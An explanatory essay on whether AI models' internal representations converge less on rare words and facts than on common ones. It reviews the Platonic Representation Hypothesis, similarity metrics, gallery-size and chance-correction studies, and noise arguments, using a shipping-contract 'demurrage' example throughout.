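# Whether AI models agree less on rare concepts than on common ones

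## What it means for two models to share a concept, and what makes a concept rare

AI models turn each input into a list of numbers. Inputs that have similar lists in one model often have similar lists in another, even when the models were trained separately. Researchers call this representational convergence, and some take it as evidence that the models have learned the same concepts. The studies behind this view mostly use ordinary text and photographs, where most of the content is common things. Models may or may not converge in the same way on words, people and facts that appeared only a few times in their training data.

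Suppose two AI agents, each built on a different company's model, are arranging a sea shipment, one for a grain exporter and the other for a shipowner. They agree on a price and on "demurrage" of 20,000 dollars a day. In a contract to hire a whole ship, demurrage is what the hirer owes the owner for keeping the ship past the agreed loading time. In container shipping, the word usually means a charge for leaving a container too long in the terminal, and some economists use it for a fee on holding money. Someone at the exporter's firm asks how anyone knows that both agents meant the same thing, and is told that the two models' representations have a similarity of 0.9 out of 1 over a large sample of English.

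This worry hardly arises for common words. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers an agent that needs another agent's concept of an avocado to match its own. It describes what must pass between them as a small seed, which grows into the intended concept because both agents share a world. A model whose training data contains "demurrage" only a few dozen times has much less knowledge from which to develop that concept. Whether the 0.9 score is reassuring depends on how such scores work.

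### Representations and their patterns

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to encode an input internally. Each number measures the activity of one artificial neuron. Within a single language model, the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses", according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

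The vectors from two models can't be compared directly. The seventeenth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the seventeenth in another, and the vectors may have different numbers of entries. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as the lack of a natural correspondence between hidden neurons across networks. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they tried to match the units of a computer model to the channels of a brain recording, and *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2008) set out to get around it. Researchers can instead work out which inputs lie close together in each model, then check whether the two patterns match. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

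A toy example with six words and two invented models shows why this works. Each model represents each word with two numbers (real models use thousands).

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ship | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| port | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| fee | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| penalty | (7, 0) | (0, 7) |
| jellyfish | (4, −30) | (−30, 4) |
| demurrage | (6, 4) | (4, 2) |

The distance from "ship" to "port" is 2 in both models, and the distance from "ship" to "fee" is 4 in both, even though the individual numbers in the two columns look unrelated. For the five common words, model B has the same positions as model A with each word's two numbers swapped. Only "demurrage" has a different position relative to the other words. It is nearest to "fee" and "penalty" in model A, but nearest to "ship" and "port" in model B.

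### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that they get closer to it as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should recover that world.

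Huh and colleagues offered several reasons to expect this. Fewer solutions work for a model that has to do many tasks than for a model that does one. A bigger model is more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further reduces the options. Huh and colleagues were hopeful about what would follow, predicting among other things that larger models should hallucinate less, provided the training data are rich enough.

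They also worked out, for an idealised world made of separate events, what the common endpoint might be. Certain models that learn which observations occur together end up with representations in which the similarity of two items $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur near each other, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the probabilities that each occurs. The quantity is large when two things occur near each other more often than they would by chance. If pictures and text both preserve these probabilities, a model trained on either learns the same similarities.

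The derivation assumes sufficient data and observations that lose no information about the underlying event. Huh and colleagues accept that real observations do lose information; a photograph, for example, cannot convey a belief in freedom of speech. Their argument does not treat rare concepts separately. Yet a model can estimate the ratio well for "ship" and "port", but has only a handful of passages for "demurrage", and it is doubtful that these are sufficient.

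Researchers dispute how much of the hypothesis the evidence supports. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the hypothesis is that models agree fully, while the evidence for it is overlap among near neighbours, a much weaker criterion. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find that this overlap is the part of the evidence that remains after statistical correction.

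### How the scores work

An alignment score is any number that says how similar two models' representations of the same inputs are. (It has nothing to do with aligning AI to human values.) Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, find its $k$ closest neighbours in each model, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by $k$. Then average over all inputs:

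$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $S_A(i)$ and $S_B(i)$ are the two neighbour lists for input $i$. The neighbours come from a fixed set of items, the gallery. In the toy case the gallery is the six words. With $k = 2$ the sum goes as follows.

| Word | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| ship | port, fee | port, fee | 1 |
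| port | ship, fee | ship, fee | 1 |
| fee | port, penalty | port, penalty | 1 |
| penalty | fee, port | fee, port | 1 |
| jellyfish | port, fee | port, fee | 1 |
| demurrage | fee, penalty | ship, port | 0 |

The average is 5/6, or 0.83, even though the one word in the contract scores zero. In a gallery of a thousand words with the same single disagreement, the average would be 0.999. Real scores can be far lower. Huh and colleagues got no higher than 0.16 between language and vision models, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The score also depends on which words are in the gallery. None of the other five words here is close in meaning to "demurrage", as "detention" would be, the container trade's word for a charge on containers kept too long outside the terminal. Two models could agree on every neighbour in a gallery like this one and still differ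 on where demurrage ends and detention begins.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models using the similarities between all pairs of items. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. For each model, CKA subtracts the average vector from every vector, then fills a square table with the similarity of each item to each other item. It multiplies the two tables cell by cell, adds up the products, and divides by the overall magnitudes of the tables to give a score between 0 and 1. Rotating a model's whole space or stretching it evenly in all directions doesn't change the score, so the swapped columns of model B don't affect it.

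For the six toy words, CKA is 0.9996, but without "jellyfish" it falls to 0.67. In both models, the great distance between "jellyfish" and the other words accounts for nearly all the variation, so the score is nearly perfect wherever each model places "demurrage". The same thing happens in realistic cases. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes CKA as a match between the two models' principal components (the directions along which their vectors vary most), with each component weighted by how much of the variation it explains. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that the score depends on the square of a component's variance, so large components affect it far more than small ones.

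Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a model's representation can be deleted before CKA detects the change. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once CKA showed a larger difference than it ordinarily does between two copies of the model trained from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). This happened only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, a simple classifier that used the layer to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews had dropped from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. If a model's information about an uncommon word is in the small components, CKA is poorly suited to detecting it, but whether the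 information is there needs separate evidence.

A third measure, KL divergence, compares what models put out. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If one model's probabilities are $P$ and the other's are $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Each word's term is weighted by $P(x)$, which is small for a rare word. Suppose $P$ gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and $Q$ gives it 0.4, with the other words adjusted in proportion. The divergence is 0.020. Suppose instead that the models differ over a rare word, to which $P$ gives 0.001 and $Q$ gives 0.0001. The divergence is then 0.0014, about a fifteenth as large, even though the models' probabilities for the rare word differ by a factor of ten.

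### What makes a concept rare

Most words are rare. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* describes how, in a long text, the second most frequent word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. The table below applies that rule to an invented collection of text with 100,000 different words, where the most common word occurs ten million times. It also gives each word's value on the Zipf scale, which *SUBTLEX-UK* (van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues, 2014) introduced. This value is the base-10 logarithm of the word's occurrences per billion words. The University of Nottingham, which hosts the *SUBTLEX-UK* word list, treats values of 1 to 3 as low frequency and 4 to 7 as high.

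| Rank of the word | Occurrences | Zipf value | Share of the text taken up by words to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 7.9 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 24% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 5.9 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.9 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2.9 | 100% |

The last 90,000 words, called the long tail, make up nine-tenths of the vocabulary but less than a fifth of the text. In real text, counts fall even faster among very infrequent words. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* reports that doubling the rank there cuts the count to less than a quarter. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most frequent word occurs 2.3 billion more times than the third most frequent, according to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025). The way a test picks its words therefore determines much of what it can find.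 A test that samples running text like that in the table will draw four words in five from the top 10,000, while one that samples the dictionary evenly will draw nine in ten from the tail.

Word counts capture only one sense of "rare". Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a rare word can consist entirely of common tokens. For example, the software that splits text into tokens may well break "demurrage" into fragments that appear in many other words.

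An entity can be rare even when the words in its name are common, and a fact can be rare even when it concerns a famous entity. A particular harbour master named John Smith may appear in only two documents, although "John" and "Smith" are both very common names. Many people write about Rotterdam, but very few write about what its port charged for a berth in 1962.

Rarity can also be measured inside the model. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the representation, which often matches a pattern a person can describe. A rare feature has a low firing rate, which is the share of text positions at which it is active. If a model had a feature for money owed because of a delay, that feature would seldom fire, even though common words can express the concept, as in "you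 pay for every day you are late." A result about one of these kinds of rarity may not carry over to the others.

Rare is different from fine-grained. The distinction between a Honda Civic and a Toyota Corolla is fine, but many texts mention both cars. It is easy to tell demurrage from a jellyfish, even though "demurrage" is a rare word. Demurrage and detention are both rare and close in meaning, and that combination should worry the exporter.

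The best recent measurements of short-range agreement concern fine distinctions in meaning. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models on sentences from the web. The models' distances correlated at about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but near 0.10 over only the closest ones. They also built an artificial example of 20 points in five groups and shuffled the points within each group, leaving the groups in place. The overall correlation stayed at 0.93, while the correlation among nearest neighbours was −0.16. Two models can therefore have a high overall score without agreeing at close range, and the meaning of a technical term depends largely on its distances to its nearest neighbours. But Wu and Khosla sorted pairs of sentences by distance, not by how often their words occur, so their result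 does not show that rare words fare worse than common ones.

### From similar position to the same meaning

Suppose the exporter's firm checked properly and found that "demurrage" has the same close neighbours in both models. Some philosophers would still deny that the models share a concept. In the 1990s Paul Churchland argued that similarity of position in a space of this kind could replace sameness of meaning. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. They imagined two people whose ideas of a rock match on hardness, colour and weight, but one of them also thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. It would be odd to call these the same idea, even though they match on the dimensions they share.

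Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If a horse in bad light triggers the same internal state as a dog, a correlation between states and things cannot settle whether that state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Two models with matching patterns might share either meaning. On the theories they favour, the state's content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

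Fodor and Lepore's standard is demanding, and people can cooperate without meeting it. For example, people with different beliefs about Nebraska can still buy each other plane tickets there. For a contract, it is enough that both parties apply the word to the same cases and that those are the cases the contract is about. Landau and Keren's emphasis on use supports this standard. Unlike similarity scores, it takes into account whether the models are right. The exporter has hired a whole ship, so the right reading of "demurrage" is the daily sum owed to the shipowner, and there are four possible relations between the two models.

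| Relation | Model A's reading | Model B's reading | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | sum owed for delaying the ship | sum owed for delaying the ship | yes |
| Both wrong alike | charge on containers in the terminal | charge on containers in the terminal | yes |
| Both wrong differently | charge on containers in the terminal | fee on holding money | no |
| One right | sum owed for delaying the ship | charge on containers in the terminal | no |

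Even an ideal alignment score could only separate the top two rows from the bottom two. Marking each model's answers separately gives two models that are both wrong the same mark, whether or not they made the same mistake. To tell all four rows apart, we need to compare both models' answers with each other and with the right answer.

Two models make a shared error when they are wrong in the same way. If models converge because they are all recovering the same world, as the Platonic claim holds, then when they agree on a rare term they should mostly be right. But Quanta Magazine raises the possibility that models trained on the same data, such as the same web pages, can also agree because they picked up the same quirks from it. If the two agents misread the clause in the same way, their calculations match and nobody notices the error until a person or a court reads the clause, whereas different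 misreadings would produce mismatched calculations as soon as a ship was late.

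## What the standard convergence tests measure

Someone told the exporter's firm that the two models have a similarity of 0.9 over a large sample of English. Researchers who test for convergence also use samples, often of only about a thousand items. Some of the usual test sets contain almost only common things, but the best-known one also includes less common ones.

### What the test sets contain

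Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, taken from a large collection called WIT. Several later studies of their hypothesis reuse the same pairs. According to *Show, Interpret and Tell* (2022), the average Wikipedia caption has about nine words, and 35% of the words belong to names of people, places, organisations and the like, compared with 20% in a comparable set of news captions. At least one name appears in 96% of Wikipedia captions. *WIT* (2021), which introduced the collection, reports that an image classifier found about 4.5 million different entities in its images, and that at least 80% of these occurred no more than three times.

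If the 1,024 pairs are typical of the collection, the original test included many obscure entities. These may be less obscure to the models, since a person who appears three times in Wikipedia's pictures may appear on thousands of other web pages. Although most of the entities are rare, the common ones may account for a large share of the pictures, just as the most frequent words account for most of a text.

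COCO, a set of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each, fits the suspicion better. *Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025), for example, used 1,000 random COCO images to compare vision and language models. *WIT* reports that its vocabulary differs greatly from COCO's. It also notes that the makers of an earlier web collection had to replace specific names with general words to make their captions resemble those researchers use for evaluation.

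ImageNet, another common choice, sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. Its validation set has the same number of photographs of each kind, so rarely photographed kinds count as much as common ones. But none of the classes is an individual person or place.

The Wikipedia caption test does not measure agreement on rare concepts, even though the captions contain obscure names. In an invented example, a photograph is captioned "Harbour office, Varnholm, 1931". A vision model usually cannot tell from the photograph that the town is Varnholm, but it can place the picture near other pictures of waterfront buildings. The language model can place the caption near other captions about harbours, because "harbour" and "office" are common words. Huh and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a caption, which dilutes whatever the model has learned about Varnholm. Any agreement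 between the two models on this item probably comes from representing the harbour, and any disagreement may arise because the photograph lacks information that the caption has.

### What an average can hide

The main studies that use these sets report averages over all items, or split them by object class or by the difficulty of a question. They do not split them by frequency, though a few studies of single words do. This matters because an average can hide poor agreement on rare items, as it did with the six toy words. Suppose that 95% of the items in a test are common and have an agreement of 0.90, while the other 5% are rare and have an agreement of 0.30. The average is

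$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.87$$

If the models agreed on the rare items as well as on the common ones, the average would be 0.90. Losing two-thirds of the agreement on rare items therefore lowers the average by only 0.03, which a reader could easily attribute to a different choice of models or captions. The same two levels of agreement give very different averages when the proportion of rare items in the test changes.

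| Share of rare items | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.60 |

A higher score on COCO than on Wikipedia captions would not show that one pair of models agrees more than another. The problem is worse for scores that compare pairs of items, such as CKA, because when 5% of the items are rare, only 0.25% of the pairs consist of two rare items. Those pairs would show whether two models distinguish "demurrage" from "detention" in the same way.

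### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 photographs to a vision model and its caption to a language model. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 10$ because images and sentences have no common measure of distance, finding neighbours among the photographs for the vision model and among the captions for the language model. Each model processes its input in successive stages, called layers, and has a separate representation at each, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

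The top score of 0.16 means that on average about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. Random lists would give about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better, and this trend mattered more for the hypothesis than the top score. The match was closest with CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions.

A second experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of a set of 19 image tasks also had representations that were more similar to one another. Neither experiment compared two language models, which is the case that concerns the exporter.

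Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred a score based on neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. The same reasoning applies to the contract, where the agents don't need to agree on how far demurrage is from jellyfish. But a neighbour-based score depends heavily on which neighbours are available.

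### Larger galleries

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when a larger gallery gives each item better neighbours to choose from. In a small gallery, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so both models pick it. In a large gallery, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car, so the two disagree even though both choices are sensible.

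Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as the starting points and enlarged the gallery around them, first to a million Wikipedia items and then to 15 million images and captions from the web. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model. They also compared models of the same kind in growing galleries, to check whether large galleries lower the score for all pairs of models.

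| Models | Neighbours counted | Smallest gallery | Largest gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA | 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA | 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Two sizes of OpenLLaMA | 1 | between 0.59 and 0.62 at every size | |
| Two sizes of DINOv2 | 1 | between 0.35 and 0.45 at every size | |

A score of 0.008 means the vision model and the language model agreed on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million in a gallery of 15 million. The same-kind pairs kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62, so a large gallery does not by itself eliminate agreement.

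When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the gallery, the score for vision and language models stayed level as the gallery grew. In a gallery of a million items, that is 10,000 neighbours, enough to cover a whole broad category. They concluded that the two kinds of model agree on an item's broad category but arrange the items within each category differently. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, also about 1%, so on their reading it too measured agreement on broad categories.

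Larger models and other model families showed the same drop in finer agreement as the gallery grew. So did comparisons of text with video and of text with sound, in galleries of up to 100,000 items. Scores were higher when Google's Gemini wrote a detailed description of about 500 words for each of the million Wikipedia images, but they still fell as the gallery grew.

The trend with capability also failed to hold when the test changed. In the million-item gallery, with ten neighbours, better language models no longer matched the vision model better. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original small test with 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the older models, those with higher scores on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge matched the vision model better, but the recent models did not continue this trend.

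One of Koepke and colleagues' results reflects the score more than the models. When they gave each caption twelve generated images instead of one, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA hardly changed. Each image's nearest neighbours were now other images made from the same caption, and the text model had no matching group of near-copies. They treat this as a limitation of the test, and it applies to any data in which one thing has many descriptions.

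### Two language models reading the same text

The collapse between vision and language is weak evidence about two agents that both learned from text. The results of Koepke and colleagues are mostly reassuring for such agents. The researchers took descriptions of ImageNet photographs and, for each model, ranked all the pairs within a class, such as one kind of dog, by distance. They then correlated the rankings of two models at a time. The correlations among six language models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would be an identical ranking.

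The researchers also checked whether the agreement is limited to the largest directions of variation, which dominate CKA. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the rankings matched best, at 0.75, when they kept only the three largest directions in each model. Restoring the others lowered the match to 0.55. The corresponding drop for a pair of language models was 0.003, so the smaller directions can carry structure that language models share.

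This agreement depends on what the models had to read. A description of several hundred words supplies most of what a model needs to place the item. A model that had seen few examples of a breed of dog in training could still sort the descriptions by colour, posture and background. In the charter, by contrast, the agents have only the word "demurrage", a daily rate and perhaps a sentence or two of context, and must supply the rest from what they learned in training.

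In the supplement to the same study, the language models' rankings on the 1,024 Wikipedia images agreed at 0.92 to 0.99 when Gemini had written the captions, whatever their length. With the original captions, a pair of models from different families agreed at only 0.75. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the captions, not to the models. But the original captions are also full of names, so the drop could also be because models agree less about obscure names than about plain descriptions. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because Gemini's captions differ from the originals in wording, detail and names. A better test would keep the form of the caption fixed and change only how well known the named thing is.

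The high agreement within classes also seems to conflict with Wu and Khosla's finding that language models' distances correlate at only about 0.10 over the closest pairs of web sentences. Differences between the two tests could explain the gap. Descriptions in one ImageNet class still vary a good deal, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when the distances are well spread out. Wu and Khosla looked only at the closest pairs, where small differences can change the order. Two language models may thus agree about the order of moderately similar things and disagree about nearly identical ones. Koepke and colleagues also chose the best-matching layers for each pair of models, which could have raised the agreement they found.

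All of these results concern fine distinctions. Enlarging a gallery makes a test finer without making its items rarer, and it does so unevenly. If researchers add random material from the web, "dog" soon gains many close competitors while "demurrage" gains almost none, so the test measures fine agreement on dogs but only coarse agreement on demurrage. Rare items could score higher than common ones for that reason alone, so a fair comparison would have to give both equally close competitors.

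### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two features that can raise the similarity scores of unrelated models. The first is the number of entries in a model's vectors. When vectors have thousands of entries and the test has only about a thousand items, two sets of random vectors match to some extent by accident, and their CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries divided by the number of items. The second is depth, because a deeper model has more chances of a high accidental score when a researcher keeps the best score over all pairs of layers. Larger models tend to have both more layers and vectors with more entries, so they can seem to converge when they do not.

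The proposed remedy is to shuffle the data. Researchers pair each image with a random caption, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and do this a few hundred times. They take the score that only 5% of the results exceed as a threshold $\tau$, and rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect match stays at one:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

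For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20 after correction. The correction is small for the ten-neighbour score on 1,024 items, because random lists overlap by about 0.01 however long the vectors are.

When applied to the original experiment, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concludes that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout. Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are not very local. They think the neighbour score and CKA both measure the same agreement on broad categories.

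Shi and colleagues dispute parts of both studies. They object that the correction calibrates the best score over all layers, so its threshold depends on whichever layer has the highest accidental CKA. For the LLaMA family, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 before correction to −0.85 after it. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families tested. The LLaMA result is weak evidence about LLaMA because it rests on only three model sizes, but it shows how much the order of the steps can matter. They conclude that convergence in the overall layout remains an open question.

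They point out that items are packed more closely in a larger gallery, so a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance. The drop therefore comes at least partly from a change in what the score compares. On COCO, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the gallery grew from 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the gallery lowered the score by about a third, whereas the overlap expected by chance would halve. For pairs of vision models, each doubling lowered the score by about 14%. The score fell by almost nothing for copies of one language model that differed only in their random seed.

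Koepke and colleagues also find stable scores when the number of neighbours stays at a fixed share of the gallery, so the two groups disagree less than it may seem. Still, the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 is not a 94% loss of some fixed quantity, because the small and large galleries are different tests. Vision and language models hardly agree on the large-gallery test, which is the harder one.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between sharing neighbours and sharing distances. The study compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, using neighbour lists and a spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. Larger models agreed more on both measures, even after correction for chance, so You and colleagues argue that the convergence extends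 beyond small neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the links that two models' trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test.

You and colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared neighbour according to how much the two models differed on its distance. When a 10% difference removed about 60% of the credit, the score kept 39% of its value. Under a rule ten times as strict, it kept 6%, and the advantage of larger models faded. Two models can therefore both list "detention" among the nearest neighbours of "demurrage" while one represents the words as almost interchangeable and the other places them well apart.

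### Untrained models

Shuffling shows what a score would be if the models were responding to unrelated inputs, but not how much of the score comes from training. To measure that, *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 trained language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, then repeated the comparison with randomly initialised models. The untrained models were more alike, with an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones, and an average neighbour score, based on five neighbours, of 0.592 against 0.435.

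Usama and Chang attribute this to the design that nearly all language models share, which makes them process the same text in similar ways even before training. Training then makes them less similar. The shuffling correction would not remove the similarity between untrained models. Two random sets of five neighbours out of 800 would overlap by less than 0.01 on average, so nearly all of the untrained models' 0.592 would remain after the correction. A similarity of 0.9 between the exporter's model and the shipowner's would mean more if someone had also measured untrained versions of both on the same sentences.

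The result also complicates any test of rare words. If two models have learned very little about a word, they may still give similar vectors to the sentences that contain it, because the sentences are the same and the networks have similar designs. High agreement on a rare word could mean that neither model has learned what it means. Usama and Chang did not test this, and their trained and untrained models differ in far more than knowledge of a few words.

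They did sort their items into groups before averaging, but by difficulty. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The neighbour score was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. If models agreed because they represented the world accurately, one would expect more agreement on the easy problems. However, the pattern is clear for science and popular misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones.

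Difficulty is a poor measure of rarity, since a hard arithmetic problem can consist entirely of common words. Researchers could apply the same procedure to word frequency by keeping the models and the 800 problems but sorting the problems by the rarest word in each. They would need word counts from text similar to the models' training data.

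## Theoretical reasons to expect less agreement on rare cases

The best-known convergence tests do not sort their items by frequency, but there are theoretical reasons to expect models to agree less on rare items. A model has little evidence about a rare word, training gives the word little weight, and the model may not have enough capacity left to learn it. However, each argument has a gap, and other effects could make two models look alike on words that neither has learned.

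### Estimates from a few co-occurrences

According to Huh and colleagues, the similarity of two items in a model approaches their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. A model can only estimate PMI from the counts in its training text. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives the likely error of such estimates. If words $x$ and $y$ occur together $n_{xy}$ times, and each occurs far more often than that, the variance of the estimate is approximately $1/n_{xy}$, so the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{n_{xy}}$. Suppose that "demurrage" occurs near "laytime", the shipping term for the agreed loading time, four times in the training text. The typical error is then about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, enough to make the association look 1.65 times too strong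 or too weak. If "ship" and "port" occur together 10,000 times, the typical error is about 1%.

The formula treats every observation as an independent draw, but Fan acknowledges that observations in real text are not independent. A writer who uses "demurrage" once will probably use it again on the same page, and websites copy one another. Four occurrences of a word may therefore provide less evidence than four independent draws would.

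Small counts also bias PMI. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) points out that PMI doesn't account for the amount of evidence and tends to be higher for sparse pairs. In a text of a trillion words, two words that only ever occur together have a PMI of 27.6 if they occur once, but only 13.8 if they occur a million times. Most pairs of rare words never occur together, so their estimated PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity.

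Language models probably don't store anything so close to PMI, though. Fan trained simple word vectors on the Brown Corpus, a small collection of English text, using a method that theory links directly to PMI. Similarity should have risen by 1 for each unit of PMI, but it rose by only 0.70. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise broader objections. A representation with a few thousand entries can reproduce the co-occurrences of billions of items only if those co-occurrences have a simple structure, and the three researchers know of no evidence for such a structure. They add that co-occurrences may differ between training sets and that it is unclear how the derivation applies to language models. The argument from PMI shows how little evidence there is about rare pairs, but it doesn't show how a model uses that evidence.

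### Signal, bias and noise

Bangachev and colleagues propose a different account, in which a model's representation of an item $X$ is

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta(X)$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has. For "demurrage", the ones might stand for payment, delay and ships. This list is the signal and is the same for every model. $M(X)$ holds the strength that a particular model gives each attribute, and the symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. $A$ assigns each attribute a direction in that model's space. Strengths and directions depend on the model's design and training, so they make up its bias. $\eta(X)$ is noise, the error that remains because training data are finite.

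The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of a range of text and image models. The resulting features usually matched better across models than the original representations did, especially between text and images, which supports the idea of a shared signal. But the test used COCO's photographs of everyday things, and the researchers discarded features active on fewer than one item in 100,000 as probable noise. The test therefore provides little evidence about rare attributes.

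On this account, the similarity of two items within a model comes from the attributes they share, the overlap between different attributes' directions, and an error of at most about three times the length of the noise. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when the overlap and error terms are small enough, an item's close neighbours are those that share many attributes with it. Two models should then have similar neighbour lists, even if their overall layouts differ. The proof does not apply when the noise is more than a third as long as the representation.

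Frequency enters through the noise, by a standard argument from statistics. Suppose each passage that contains a word gives the model an independent, imperfect reading of where the word belongs, with an error of variance $\sigma^2$. The model averages $n$ such readings. The variances of independent errors add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

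and the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A word seen 100 times has an error of $\sigma/10$, while a word seen a million times has an error of $\sigma/1000$, a hundred times smaller. Halving the error takes four times as many passages.

In a hypothetical case, the signal has length 1 and the noise in a single passage has length $\sigma = 10$. If two models have the same signal, no bias and independent noise, the expected similarity of their representations is about $1/(1+\sigma^2/n)$, where $n$ is the number of passages and a similarity of 1 is a perfect match.

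| Times seen | Length of the noise | Similarity between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

With these figures, the proof about neighbours stops applying somewhere below a thousand occurrences. Neighbour lists should also start to degrade at higher counts than the table suggests. Noise moves items into and out of a list, and the number that move is roughly proportional to the size of the noise, so the neighbour score should fall linearly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ grows. Bangachev and colleagues report approximately this pattern for common English words.

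Across 435 pairs of representations in the same study, agreement also tended to be higher when the less-trained member of the pair had seen more text. That fits the account, but models trained on more text also tend to be newer and larger, and a regression cannot fully separate these effects.

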